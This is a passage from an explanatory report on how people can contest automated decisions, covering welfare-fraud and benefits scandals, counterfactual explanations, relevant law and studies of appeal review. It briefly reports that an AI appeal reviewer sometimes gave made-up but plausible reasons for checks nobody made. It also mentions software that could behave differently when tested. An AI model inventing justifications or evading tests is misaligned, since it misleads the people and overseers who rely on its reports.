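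The case has moved slowly since then. In August the families objected in *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) that the company was trying to add a new defence more than a year after the deadline. On 1 September the US District Court for the District of Minnesota allowed the company to amend its answer and gave the families until 14 October to name their experts. No court had yet ruled on whether nH Predict led to wrongful denials.

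A verdict might not settle whether silence hid errors. The contract claims depend on who made the decisions, so the families could win even if many of the denials were medically correct. The Review Board's papers may be more informative, because they could show whether anyone at the company noticed successful appeals and treated them as a warning.

### Would more complaints have helped?

The table sorts the four cases by the three explanations.

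| Case | Too few people complained | Officials treated complaints as isolated | Reviewers upheld wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiDAS | Strong evidence: about 44,000 unappealed findings were wrong | Some evidence: appeal rulings suggested faulty data | No clear evidence |
| Robodebt | Some evidence: about one tribunal ruling on averaging for every 700 people who wrongly paid | Main explanation: the department kept averaging despite hundreds of rulings against it | Some evidence: 114 rulings accepted averaging |
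| Dutch childcare benefits | Some evidence: few of the CAF 11 families took their case to the highest court | Strong evidence: ministers saw CAF 11 as an exception until 2019 | Main explanation: the highest court accepted "all or nothing" for eight years |
| nH Predict | Alleged | Unknown | Unknown, though the alleged overturn rate suggests that reviewers often sided with patients |

Australian officials treated each ruling as if it settled only one person's case, although they had good reason to know that the rulings applied to everyone with an averaged debt.

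More appeals would probably have helped most in Michigan. The agency reversed most of the findings when it rechecked them, so independent judges would probably have reversed many too, and tens of thousands of appeals would have been hard to ignore. In Australia, ten times as many appeals to the tribunal's first tier would have produced thousands of private rulings. The expense might eventually have forced the department to stop, but a single appeal to the second tier could have made the problem public much sooner.

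In the Dutch case, by contrast, poor review of earlier challenges may have caused some of the parents' silence. Each ruling in favour of the tax authority gave other families a good reason not to contest its decisions, and a parent who expected to lose in 2015 was probably right.

These cases may still understate how often silence hides errors, since we know about them only because people complained loudly enough to start lawsuits and inquiries. A system that made thousands of mistakes nobody contested would probably never appear on a list of known failures. Michigan found most of its errors when a lawsuit and a member of Congress pressured it to reopen the files of people who had never appealed.

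## What must a person know, and be entitled to, in order to contest a decision?

Parents in the Dutch CAF 11 case lacked the information they needed to object. More information isn't always enough, because an organisation can explain a refusal, and even advise someone on how to succeed next time, without giving them any way to show that it made a mistake.

Suppose a woman applies for a bank loan. She earns $48,000 a year and owes $4,000, but the bank overlooked her second job and recorded her income as $38,000. Its software subtracts twice an applicant's debt from their income and approves the loan if the result is at least $35,000. Using the bank's record, it calculates $38,000 − 2 × $4,000 = $30,000 and refuses the loan. With her real income, the result would have been $40,000, and she would have got the loan.

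The bank could give her three kinds of information:

| Information | Question it answers | In her case |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation | Why did the bank refuse? | Her income was too low for her debt |
| Recourse, in the machine-learning sense | What could she change to get a loan next time? | Earn $5,000 more, or pay off $2,500 of debt |
| Grounds for contesting | Why was the refusal wrong? | The bank recorded $38,000, but she earns $48,000 |

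The explanation and the advice describe the software accurately, but both assume the bank's record is correct. Freiesleben, Meding and König note in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) that researchers have developed many methods for recourse but far fewer for contesting decisions.

### How software finds the smallest change

A counterfactual explanation describes how someone's data would have to differ for the software to reach another decision. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed such explanations because an organisation can produce them without revealing or even understanding the software's internal workings. Their method looks for an altered set of data, *x′*, that makes the following sum as small as possible:

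*λ*(*f*(*x′*) − *y′*)² + *d*(*x*, *x′*)

Here *x* is the applicant's recorded data, *f*(*x′*) is the software's output for the altered data, and *y′* is the output she wants. The squared term penalises altered data that doesn't produce that output, and the distance *d* penalises large changes. The method gradually raises the weight *λ* until the output is close enough to *y′*.

To compare a change in income with a change in debt, Wachter and colleagues divide each change by how much that item typically varies between people, measured by the median absolute deviation (the median distance from the median), then add up the results. Suppose this deviation is $10,000 for income and $2,000 for debt. Raising the woman's income by $5,000 counts as a distance of 0.5, and cutting her debt by $2,500 counts as 1.25. The closest counterfactual is therefore that she would have got the loan with a recorded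 income of $43,000.

The closest change isn't necessarily one she can make. Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, instead look for the set of changes, *a*, that

minimises cost(*a*; *x*), subject to *f*(*x* + *a*) = +1 and *a* ∈ *A*(*x*).

The condition *f*(*x* + *a*) = +1 means the software must approve her after the changes. *A*(*x*) is the set of changes feasible for someone in her position. For example, she can gain a doctorate but not lose one, and she can't become younger or hold half a credit card. If she would find it easier to pay off $2,500 than to earn $5,000 more, the recommendation under a suitable cost function would be to pay off the debt.

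The method works for linear models, which add up weighted factors as the bank's formula does. It either finds the easiest feasible change or proves that none exists. The proof is useful because even a simple, fully transparent model can leave some people with no way to get approved, for instance by weighting age heavily. A bank can also remove people's recourse by raising the required score, without changing anything else about the model.

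American lenders already have to send rejected applicants an "adverse action notice" with the principal reason for the refusal. Ustun and colleagues suggest adding a list of changes that would each lead to approval. In their example, an applicant could go from five credit cards to three, or cut a debt from $3,250 to $1,000.

### Why "earn $5,000 more" doesn't help

Both methods start from *x*, the data in the bank's files. If *x* is wrong, the advice may be useless. The woman already earns $5,000 more than the software requires, so she needs the bank to correct its record, not a better-paid job. If she took the advice literally, she would try to raise her income to $53,000.

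Whether she discovers the mistake depends partly on how the bank words its letter. If the letter reads only "Earn $5,000 more," she won't see it. In an example from Wachter and colleagues, the bank states both the applicant's income, £30,000, and the income it would have approved, £45,000. A letter in that form would include the $38,000 figure, and she would immediately see that it was wrong.

Wachter and colleagues think counterfactuals can help people correct inaccurate data about themselves. European law gives people a right to make such corrections, but they argue that it doesn't require organisations to specify which records most influenced a decision. Someone might have to check tens of thousands of items, and a counterfactual can identify the few that mattered.

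She would still need some luck to receive a counterfactual that exposes the error. Huang and Grote (2026) point out in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* that many counterfactuals can be true of the same decision, and that nothing ensures the person receives the one that does. If the bank told her only that she would have got the loan with a debt of $1,500, she would learn nothing about her recorded income. Huang and Grote suggest a simpler remedy for this kind of mistake, in which the bank shows applicants its records and asks them to confirm that the records are correct.

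### Counterfactuals that reveal discrimination

Counterfactuals are more promising when the software used information it shouldn't have. Wachter and colleagues tested their method on a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and admission test scores. They asked what changes to each of five students' data would have produced an average predicted grade. For both Black students, the changes included switching their race to white, which showed that the prediction depended on race. For the three white students, only the test score had to change. Wachter and colleagues warn that race may still have affected a decision even if a counterfactual leaves it unchanged.

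Tools designed for recourse would usually omit this evidence. People can't change their race or age, so *A*(*x*) excludes those changes, and the software never reports that they would have altered the result. Huang and Grote observe that the facts useful for planning a new application hardly overlap with those useful for challenging the old one.

Checking for discrimination can also take many counterfactuals. A rejected job applicant might not have got an interview if she had been white, or if she had been a man, but might have got one if she had been a white man. With three characteristics that the employer isn't allowed to consider, each with two possible values, there are seven combinations to check, and with ten there are 1,023. An organisation that chooses which counterfactuals to disclose can leave out those that might embarrass it.

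Huang and Grote set a fairly low standard for contestability. The information a person is given has to show a serious possibility of error, enough to trigger a review, but it doesn't have to prove that the decision should be reversed. They conclude that counterfactual explanations alone often fail to meet even this standard. They propose letting people choose their own questions to put to the software, with help from case workers who know what to ask. This would be more expensive than sending everyone an automatically generated sentence, and the number of questions would have to be limited to protect other people's data.

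### Three kinds of evidence that a decision was wrong

A strange explanation may suggest that something is wrong with the software without showing that the decision itself was wrong. Freiesleben and colleagues demonstrate this with a model trained on German credit data. It refused an applicant who asked for 1,344 marks but would have approved the same person for 1,382. It is hard to see why asking for 38 marks more should make someone a better risk. But the mistake could be in approving the larger loan, in which case the refusal was right. (They had deliberately let the model overfit its training data. It was right about 68% of test applicants, slightly fewer than if it had approved everyone.)

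The framework defines a wrong decision by comparing what the software did with two standards. The first is what the bank would decide if it knew the true probability of repayment for someone with the applicant's real characteristics. The second, stricter standard is what the bank would decide if it knew whether this particular applicant would repay. Both standards use the bank's own goals, so the framework doesn't cover objections to those goals, such as that the bank demands too much certainty or relies on discriminatory data.

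They identify three kinds of evidence that could justify reversing a decision: wrong input values, equally good models that give different results, and relevant facts that the software didn't use.

The woman is contesting a wrong input value. She has to prove that she earns $48,000, perhaps with payslips, and show that the software would approve her at that income. Proving only that the record is wrong wouldn't be enough, because if she really earned $40,000, the corrected result would be $32,000 and the software would still refuse. So she needs to see the data the bank used and either know the formula or be able to test the software with the right figure.

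Suppose the bank's record was correct and she earns $38,000. She might still have a case if other, equally good models would have approved her. Developers make many arbitrary choices when they train a model, such as the random numbers that start the process, and these can change the result for individuals without affecting overall accuracy. If the bank trains 100 equally good models, 70 might refuse her and 30 approve her. The 70 are wrong if she should get the loan, and the 30 are wrong if she shouldn't, so a model picked at random has at least a 30% chance of being wrong about her.

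The disagreement among the models shows that her result depended partly on an arbitrary choice, which is a good reason for someone to look at the case again. It doesn't show which answer is correct, or that her refusal has at least a 30% chance of being wrong. If refusing her was correct, all 70 models that refused were right.

A loan applicant might also know something that the software didn't take into account. For example, she may have signed a contract for a better-paid job that starts next month, when the application form didn't ask about future income. The refusal may have been reasonable given what the bank knew, but the contract could raise her chance of repaying by enough to reverse the decision. The bank's models probably don't include such contracts, so she has to persuade a person that hers matters.

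Freiesleben and colleagues support this idea with a theorem that an ideal decision-maker makes no more mistakes on average when it considers more evidence. The theorem holds if the bank lends whenever repayment is more likely than not, but it can fail if the bank is stricter. Suppose the bank requires an 80% chance of repayment and has 200 applicants who each appear to have an 85% chance. It approves them all, and 30 default. New information then divides them into 100 people with a 79% chance and 100 with a 91% chance. The bank now refuses the first group, 79 of whom would have repaid, and approves the second, 9 of whom default. It makes 88 mistakes instead of 30. This may still be better for the bank if a default costs it much more than a lost customer. But it gives applicants a reason to prefer a right to submit their own evidence over a rule that the bank should collect as much information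 as it can.

### Evidence and outcomes in 168 legal cases

Someone can have good grounds for contesting a decision and still fail. Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, describes five ways this happens. Applied to the loan, they are:

- **Opacity:** the bank gives no reason for the refusal.
- **Explanation without evidence:** the bank tells her that her income was too low but won't show her the figure it used.
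- **Evidence without a forum:** she can prove that the figure is wrong, but the bank doesn't accept appeals.
- **A forum without standards:** the bank accepts her appeal, but the reviewer can reject it for any reason.
- **Standards without remedies:** the reviewer agrees with her, but nobody corrects the record or reconsiders the loan.

Stewart argues that laws and research have concentrated on opacity, and that evidence matters more. To test this, Stewart collected 168 legal and regulatory cases from 2012 to 2025 in which people challenged algorithmic systems, and classified each by whether the challengers got access to evidence about how the system had treated people. Full access meant that they obtained the inputs and outputs, plus either the system's logic or comparable cases. Partial access could mean seeing only the outputs, or patterns across many people. In 120 of the cases, the outcome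 was known:

| Access to evidence | Succeeded | Failed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 45 | 6 | 88% |
| Partial | 56 | 2 | 97% |
| Any access (full or partial) | 101 | 8 | 93% |
| None | 1 | 10 | 9% |

Six of the eight failures with access were lawsuits against online platforms. Stewart attributes these failures to Section 230, an American law that protects platforms from liability for content their users post, and which can therefore rule out a claim even when the person has evidence.

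In 2023 an American employment regulator won a $365,000 settlement from the tutoring company iTutorGroup after showing that its software had a pattern of rejecting applicants over 55. By contrast, in 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court let a judge use a risk score in sentencing Eric Loomis, who couldn't examine how the software had calculated it.

The quality of the explanation made almost no difference. Among people with access to evidence, 94% succeeded whether they had received a detailed explanation or none. The four people who had a detailed explanation but no access to evidence all failed. This fits Stewart's argument, although four cases are very few.

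The study can't show that giving people evidence would make them succeed. Lawyers tend to turn down cases they can't prove, judges may order disclosure more readily when a case looks strong, and people may drop a case if the evidence shows they were treated properly. Suppose 100 people get access to a bank's records. Sixty find no mistake and drop their cases, and 38 of the other 40 win. The success rate among completed cases would be 95%, although only 38 of the 100 people won. Stewart acknowledges these problems and presents the results as a description of where litigated cases fail.

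Problems with the classification also make the exact percentages less reliable, though they would not reverse such a large difference. Stewart coded all the cases alone and recoded 50 of them two weeks later. The classification of access was the same in 47, but this shows only that Stewart was consistent. The paper's tables give different figures for how many cases without access succeeded, either one in 11 or one in 13. The case list also records no access for three lawsuits that the text describes as failing despite having it.

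Stewart's definition of success is also generous. The list counts Robodebt, Michigan's fraud system and the Dutch childcare benefits affair as successes with full access, although people spent years fighting each of them. It includes enforcement actions that had little to do with individual decisions, such as one against a company that falsely advertised a "robot lawyer". It also leaves out everyone who never made a formal challenge.

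### Letting people test the system

Stewart proposes a right to "counterfactual interrogation", which would let someone who received an adverse decision submit altered versions of their own data and see how the result changes. The woman could enter her real income of $48,000 and get a record showing that the software would have approved her. She would choose which data to vary, whereas the bank makes that choice in an ordinary counterfactual explanation.

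People would have 30 days to request access and could run up to 50 tests. They would see scores and rankings but not the model itself. The organisation would have to keep the version of the model that made the decision, and if it hadn't, a reviewer would assume in the person's favour. A person could appeal if the result changed without explanation, for example if changing a detail that shouldn't matter turned a refusal into an approval or moved the applicant by more than 15 percentile points. The organisation would then have to justify the difference.

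In Stewart's hypothetical example, software rejects Maria, a 58-year-old engineer, because she scores 0.42 and needs 0.60. If she changes only her graduation year, from 1991 to 2011, her score rises to 0.71. The employer would have to explain why a recent graduate with the same skills and experience is a better candidate.

The proposal is untested, and Stewart admits that the 15-point threshold is a judgement that regulators would have to adjust. Companies could also program the software to behave differently during tests, as some carmakers did to cheat on emissions tests. Stewart suggests that regulators carry out surprise inspections to catch this.

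A bigger problem is that running tests takes effort and some idea of what to look for. People too tired to fill in an appeal form are unlikely to design 50 experiments. Stewart proposes letting them request a standard set of tests with a plain-language summary, along with public funding for professional help. The standard tests should catch common kinds of discrimination, but they would probably miss an unrecorded second job unless someone first asked the woman about her income.

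### What the law provides in December 2026

In the European Union, the woman's position would depend on whether a person had meaningfully considered her application. Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions made solely by automated means if they have legal or similarly significant effects, and refusal of online credit is one of the regulation's examples. As Rijo (2026) explains in *Explaining automated decision-making*, a decision still falls under the article if the reviewer approves every score without thinking.

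A bank may still automate such decisions if this is necessary for a contract, if the law authorises it or if the applicant explicitly consents. If the bank relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let applicants get human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. Applicants can also ask for a copy of the data the bank holds on them, which is how the woman could discover the $38,000.

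Wachter and colleagues noticed an odd consequence of these rules. If a person reconsiders the application and refuses it again, the new decision is no longer solely automated, so the applicant would lose the special right to contest it.

Two rulings by the EU's highest court have made Article 22 more useful to borrowers. In December 2023 the court ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company. It held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it, so credit bureaus can't avoid the article by leaving the final decision to a bank.

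In February 2025, in a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that organisations must explain the procedure and principles they actually applied. According to Rijo, they can't refuse just by claiming a trade secret, but must submit the claim to the responsible authority or court. In May 2025, an Austrian court ordered a credit agency to provide a proper explanation within four weeks.

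In the Dun & Bradstreet judgment, the court also suggested that an organisation could meet its duty by describing how far different personal data would have changed the result. This resembles a counterfactual explanation and has the same main weakness: the organisation could choose which differences to describe. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR can be read more broadly, to let people test the software and learn whether equally good models give different results. But this is their interpretation, and Stewart notes that the SCHUFA ruling didn't address whether people may test a system.

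Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation of significant adverse decisions that an organisation bases on the output of certain high-risk systems, including those that assess creditworthiness. Unlike Article 22, it can apply even if a person makes the final decision. It entitles people to learn what role the system played and the main elements of the decision, but not to have the decision changed. The right was originally due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems of this kind by up to 16 months. That could delay the right in practice, because it depends on which systems count as high-risk.

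The United Kingdom loosened its rules on automated decisions on 5 February 2026, when Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR replaced the old Article 22. Rijo reports that organisations may now make significant automated decisions if they provide safeguards, with stricter limits when they use sensitive data such as health records. The safeguards in Article 22C include telling people about the decision and letting them contest it. A British applicant therefore keeps the right to challenge a refusal but has less protection against having the decision automated.

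The United States has no general equivalent of Article 22. Federal credit laws entitle rejected borrowers to the main reasons for the refusal and let them dispute errors in their credit reports. As Stewart points out, these laws don't let borrowers check the lender's calculation or test whether a correction would change the result. The woman might learn that her income was too low without seeing what income figure the bank had used.

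California will go further on 1 January 2027, when its rules on automated decision-making technology begin to apply to businesses. A business will generally have to let people opt out of automated decisions about matters such as jobs and housing, unless it offers an appeal to a human reviewer who has the authority to overturn the result.

A right offers more protection if violating it is expensive. Rijo links Article 22 to an €825 million fine against Uber in Europe. A fine that large could persuade other companies to check their systems, but it doesn't by itself restore a driver's account or correct anyone's record. Drivers had already used the GDPR against Uber themselves. Stewart's list includes several Dutch cases in which drivers for Uber and its rival Ola won access to information.

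### Who benefits from a right to contest?

People disagree about whether individuals should have a right to contest at all. The legal scholars Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban support such a right, including against private companies, and see the ability to challenge significant decisions as a core principle of the rule of law. American proposals for regulating algorithms have mostly relied on audits and other checks of whole systems, which Kaminski and Urban think neglects what the organisation owes to each person. A country can have both system-wide checks and individual rights, as the GDPR does, although Freiesleben and colleagues quote Kaminski and Urban as calling the GDPR's right to contest "barely articulated".

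Aziz Huq, also a legal scholar, is more sceptical in Psyche's *When a machine does you wrong, what should you do*. Huq discusses the International Baccalaureate, which cancelled its 2020 exams because of the pandemic and estimated 175,000 students' grades partly from data on their schools. If the estimates favoured wealthy schools, wealthy families could keep any grades that were too high and get low ones raised, because they would be better able to appeal. Some might win increases their children didn't deserve. Huq also doubts that human reviewers improve on algorithms, though that depends on how organisations run their reviews.

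Huq would rather give people a right to a well-calibrated system, enforced through compulsory audits or an ombudsman, because individual complaints give an incomplete picture.

The American insurance data support part of this argument, since poorer households were less likely to have a denial contested and slightly less likely to win. But whether unequal use of appeals harms the people who don't appeal depends on whether one person's success leaves less for others. Suppose a bank wrongly refuses 1,000 richer and 1,000 poorer applicants, and appeals correct 40% of the errors for the richer group and 10% for the poorer one. That leaves 600 richer and 900 poorer applicants wrongly refused. The gap is unfair, but the poorer group is still better off than it would be without appeals, as long as the bank can make the extra loans. If the students were competing for a fixed number of university places,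 a higher grade for one could take a place from another, and Huq's objection would be much stronger.

An audit also can't replace an individual right for someone whose record is wrong. It might show that the bank has the wrong income for 3% of applicants, but the woman would still need a way to prove that she was one of them. But if she won an appeal, the bank might correct only her file. Showing every applicant the income on record before deciding, as Huang and Grote suggest, would also help people who would never appeal.

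## Which kinds of review do people want, and do they correct errors?

People mostly want automated refusals to be reviewed by a human who will listen to them and can change the decision. Such a reviewer can still miss mistakes. Reviewers seem to correct errors mainly when they check something the software didn't, but a review can seem fair even if nobody checks anything.

### Appeals that didn't make moderation seem fairer

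In *At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants*, Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios (2020) report a large online experiment on social media moderation that compared several forms of appeal with no appeal. None of the appeals improved how fair, accountable or trustworthy people found the decision, or how much control they felt they had.

This seems to conflict with the loan and hiring experiments, in which people valued the chance to appeal. But those participants only read that they could appeal, while people in the moderation experiment wrote appeals. People may like having the option to appeal more than they like using it. The result also doesn't prove that appeals have no effect, because the experiment could have missed a small one.

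What people wrote suggests another explanation. They argued that the decision was wrong, but they also objected to the goal of moderating content, to automating moderation, and to the system's overall inconsistency. An ordinary appeal settles only whether one post broke the rules, so someone who thinks the rule shouldn't exist could win an appeal and still consider the system unfair.

Some users also have trouble with the appeals themselves. In *‘Dysfunctional’ appeals and failures of algorithmic justice in Instagram and TikTok*, Carolina Are studied activists, sex workers, sex educators and others who had used automated appeals to try to recover posts or accounts, and found worrying loopholes in the process.

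In *Contestability For Content Moderation* (2021), Vaccaro, Xiao and colleagues asked users to design better ways to contest moderation decisions. They held nine small workshops with people of colour, LGBTQ+ people and artists, all groups that moderation had harmed. Two-thirds of the participants had been moderated or had a friend who had been. In their designs, participants asked for more representation of groups like theirs, better communication and more compassion.

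Representation could make decisions more accurate as well as more welcome, since a reviewer who knows a community may recognise that someone is quoting a slur to complain about it. Compassion is less likely to improve accuracy. The participants had volunteered for a two-hour workshop, so they may want more involvement than most users.

### A reviewer who can be persuaded

People may want a human reviewer because they expect to have more influence over a person. Lyons, Miller and Velloso (2023), in *Algorithmic Decisions, Desire for Control, and the Preference for Human Review*, proposed that people seek control over a review to improve their chance of a good outcome. In their online study, people with a stronger desire for control over their lives more strongly preferred human review. Interaction with the reviewer mattered because it gave people influence and made sure the reviewer understood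 the case.

That influence can make a review more accurate if the person supplies a fact that the software lacked. But if a claimant wins by being charming, the reviewer has reversed a decision without finding a mistake. A review that rewards persuasion also favours people who speak well, which several of the Irula women near Chennai felt they couldn't do.

Platforms have practical reasons to limit what people can write in an appeal. TSPA's *User Appeals*, a guide from a professional association for people who work in content moderation, warns that users may use an open text box to send employees abuse and threats. A user might also include legally important information that reaches a team with no procedure for handling it. A form with only fixed options avoids both problems, but it may leave no room for a fact that would show the decision was wrong.

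### What people said they would need

Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability*, asked 21 people how they would challenge an accusation of illegally renting out their homes to tourists. The case came from Amsterdam, which had proposed software to estimate the probability that a reported home was an illegal holiday rental. The city had not started using it by January 2024. All the participants had rented out their homes, mostly in the Netherlands or Spain.

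Each participant read a fictional letter with their own name and their city's logo. It gave them a first warning, mentioned a possible penalty of up to €21,750, and allowed six weeks to object by phone. They then saw information about the software, including the data it used and the factors that had raised their risk score. The researchers asked what they would contest, how they would do it and what they would need to know.

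Their answers covered three needs:

- **Help making sense of the decision:** they wanted to discuss the information with officials and outsiders, and to learn what they could do about the accusation.
- **Support in contesting it:** they wanted help from the city and from other people in the same position.
- **Someone responsible:** they wanted to see who in the organisation had done what, and who would answer for a mistake.

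These people were probably better equipped than most to manage without help. Four had a background in law and five in computer science, and a third of the group knew a lot about AI. If even they wanted help, people with less education or money might need more of it. But the accusation was hypothetical, and someone facing a real penalty might care more about cancelling it than about understanding it.

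The letter also shows how a review can start by assuming that the violation happened. It said owners could call to give "an explanation for this violation". An owner who had broken the rules could use that call to ask for leniency, but an owner the software had wrongly flagged would first have to convince the official that there was no violation.

### How a human decision-maker changes perceptions

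Many of the same researchers used the rental case to test whether human involvement makes a decision seem fairer. For *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2025), Yurrita, Verma and colleagues first interviewed 21 people who rented out property, then ran an online experiment with 223 participants. The experiment varied three details, which made eight versions:

- whether the software sent the warning by itself, or a civil servant considered its output and decided whether to send one
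- whether the software calculated a probability or checked a list of conditions
- whether it used public records or camera footage.

Participants rated the decision-maker's ability, benevolence (concern for the people affected) and integrity (adherence to sound principles) on scales from −3 to 3. They then rated how fair the process was.

Only the presence of a civil servant clearly made a difference. It accounted for about 32% of the variation in ratings of ability, 24% for integrity and 18% for benevolence, although the researchers hadn't planned the integrity comparison. With a civil servant, the average benevolence rating rose from −1.68 to −0.49, but people still didn't think the decision-maker cared much about them. Neither the type of software nor the source of its data had a detectable effect on integrity ratings by itself.

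Ability and integrity seemed to matter for fairness. Fairness ratings were 0.42 points higher for each extra point for ability and 0.63 points higher for each extra point for integrity. Benevolence had no detectable association with fairness once the analysis included the other two. A city might therefore raise fairness ratings more by showing that its officials are competent and principled than by sending a kinder letter.

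The civil servant's effect is consistent with the loan and hiring experiments, where people valued having a human make the final decision. Having a human check only the doubtful cases had no detectable effect.

These ratings show how people feel about a civil servant's involvement, but not how many mistakes the civil servant would catch. The description would have fitted both an official who studied each file and one who nearly always agreed with the software. People also gave slightly higher integrity ratings if they agreed with the city's rental policy, though their agreement has no bearing on whether the software had flagged the right homes.

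### Do people catch the software's mistakes?

Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 documents that require or recommend such oversight, including 23 laws and bills, and compared what they expect of people with research on how people use algorithms. Green found that the vast majority of this research suggests people cannot reliably perform any of the oversight functions the policies call for. For example, they often rely too much on the algorithm's advice.

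Green thinks such policies can be worse than useless. A government may feel safe adopting a flawed algorithm because an official has to approve each result, and that official may then take the blame when something goes wrong. Simply removing the official would leave the algorithm to decide alone, so Green would require an agency to justify in writing why it should use an algorithm and provide evidence that any human oversight works. The agency could start using the algorithm only after public review and approval.

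Michigan's experience fits the argument, since many of its fraud findings were wrong even when staff had played some part.

But Green's argument is about people who use an algorithm while making a decision, such as a judge with a risk score. An appeal can give a reviewer advantages that the judge lacks: a claimant who says what is wrong, new documents, and perhaps more time. A reviewer who looks only at the score and the original file has none of these advantages and might defer to the software just as the judge does.

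More recent evidence from lending shows that people can improve on an algorithm even when they see its output first. The online lender LendingClub randomly selected some borrowers for verification, which led a person to review the algorithm's decision. *Second Opinions* compared borrowers with identical credit profiles and found that those selected paid significantly higher interest rates. The human adjustments predicted defaults beyond what the AI had predicted. The study concludes that the reviewers had detected hidden risk, and that the higher rates didn't cause the defaults.

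These reviews seem to have made the lender's decisions more accurate, but few borrowers would ask for one. The lender chose whom to check, and the corrections tended to cost borrowers money, so the study doesn't show that reviewers would be equally good at noticing when the algorithm had charged someone too much. It does suggest that people can improve on an algorithm's answer after seeing it.

How often a reviewer disagrees with the software is not enough to measure the reviewer's contribution. *The Value of Man in AI Man* studies a company where AI processes every small-business loan application and loan officers make the final decisions. It treats the difference between the final decision and the AI's recommendation as the value that officers contribute. But an officer who changed recommendations at random would also differ from the AI. The lender needs repayment data to tell whether the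 changes helped, and it can't get that data for applicants the officers refused.

### Software that helps decide appeals

Some organisations now use AI to review appeals as well as to make the original decisions. *Reviewing the Reviewer* (Du, Li and Huang, 2026) describes a system for reviewing sellers' appeals against restrictions on a large online marketplace. Two of the three authors work at Amazon. Normally, one employee examines the appeal, and a second reviews it if the first rejects it. The AI tries to reach the same decision as the second employee, using the evidence and the first employee's notes.

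A language model doing this on its own agreed with the second reviewers 70.8% of the time. Agreement rose to 87.5% when the system had to identify the checks behind each conclusion and could ask for more information instead of deciding. Adding a searchable collection of past cases raised it to 95.8%, and agreement was 96.3% after the marketplace began using the system.

The researchers found that second reviewers often reversed a rejection because they had made extra checks, not because they had reasoned better about the same facts. They might look up a supplier or compare an invoice with transaction records. The language model couldn't predict the results of checks that nobody had made. It sometimes produced made-up but plausible reasons instead, such as that a supplier's documents appeared authentic. The full system is meant to identify the missing check and request the evidence, such as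 an original invoice.

This is probably the most useful finding for anyone designing a review, whether people or software carry it out. In the home-care case, even a brilliant reviewer would confirm the cut to eighteen hours if they had only the outdated register, while an average reviewer could find the mistake in five minutes by phoning the woman and asking who lived with her.

Du and colleagues treat the second reviewers' decisions as correct, so their test measures the AI's agreement with those reviewers rather than its accuracy. If a second reviewer wrongly upholds a restriction and the AI agrees, that counts as a success.

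The marketplace also worried more about reinstating dishonest sellers than about rejecting honest ones. The system had 100% precision on approvals, meaning second reviewers agreed with every approval it made. Suppose it considers 1,000 rejected appeals, of which second reviewers would approve 100. It could approve 63 of these, reject everyone else, and still score 96.3% for agreement and 100% for precision, while 37 of the 100 sellers who should have been reinstated stay restricted. This only illustrates what the two percentages could miss, since the real system might ask many of those sellers for more evidence.

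### When the review shares the software's mistakes

According to TSPA, companies usually review appeals in much the same way as the original violations, often with the same basic tools and systems. This helps avoid a cycle in which a platform restores a post, removes it again and then restores it after another appeal, which might happen if the two stages followed different standards.

But a reviewer who works like the software is likely to repeat its mistakes. Suppose software refuses 1,000 people, all of them appeal, and 100 of the refusals are wrong. Two possible reviewers are each right 90% of the time. One makes mistakes unrelated to the software's. The other learned from the same data as the software and repeats 70 of the software's 100 mistakes.

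| | Independent reviewer | Reviewer who learned from the same data |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 900 | 900 |
| Wrong refusals reversed | 90 | 30 |
| Correct refusals reversed | 90 | 30 |
| Agreement with the software | 82% | 94% |
| Wrong refusals that stand | 10 | 70 |

An overseer who tested both reviewers would find them equally accurate, and might choose the second because it agrees with the software more often. But with the second reviewer, seven in ten people who were wrongly refused would lose their appeal, compared with one in ten with the first.

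A shared model does less harm when the mistake is in the data. If the loan applicant proves that she earns $48,000, the bank can enter the new figure in the same software and approve her. But if an applicant's data is correct and the fault lies in how the software weighs it, running the software again will normally give the same answer.

A human reviewer who follows the same rules could correct that kind of fault, but could not correct a bad rule. According to Appeals Centre's *New EU Digital Right*, reviewers at Appeals Centre Europe are independent of the platforms but apply the platforms' content policies, along with the centre's own framework. If a platform allows nudity in art but its software removed a painting, the reviewers can rule that the removal was wrong, although only the platform can restore the painting. An artist who thinks the platform should allow more nudity needs somebody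 with the power to change the policy. Many Dutch parents had this problem when their objections went to staff who applied the same "all or nothing" rule that had produced the original decision.

A review can correct a decision without fixing the fault that caused it. In an example from Vaccaro and colleagues, Facebook once required people to use their real names, and its software systematically suspended Native Americans with surnames such as Brown Eyes or Lone Hill. Many users appealed, and Lance Brown Eyes got his name back, but the company did not change the software. It changed the process only after the community went to the press.

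### A popular review that leaves errors in place

People might be satisfied with a review because it works or just because they like having one. Vaccaro (2020), in *Configuration and control in social media systems*, found that control settings made social media users more satisfied whether or not the settings worked. News feed settings are different from appeals, which didn't improve perceptions in the same research, but the finding shows that satisfaction can be a poor test of whether a control does anything.

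Suppose a benefits agency receives 1,000 appeals, 300 of which challenge refusals that were wrong. It could have an official check the records and send a letter, or offer a phone call with a sympathetic official who sees only the software's score. Suppose also that one in five people who think the review was unfair complain further.

| | Records check and letter | Sympathetic phone call |
|---|---|---|
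| People who think the review was fair | 450 | 750 |
| Further complaints | 110 | 50 |
| Wrong refusals reversed | 240 | 60 |
| Correct refusals reversed | 20 | 20 |
| Overturn rate | 26% | 8% |
| Wrong refusals that stand | 60 | 240 |

If the agency switched from letters to calls, complaints would fall by more than half, but uncorrected errors would quadruple. Managers might see the lower overturn rate and conclude that the software had improved. Over time, people who heard that appeals rarely succeed might stop filing them, which would make the record look even better.

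The agency could combine these reviews by having an official talk to the claimant and then check what she said against other records. That would give people the contact they want and produce the information the software lacked. It would cost more than either review alone, so an agency that judged its reviews only by complaints would have little reason to pay for it.

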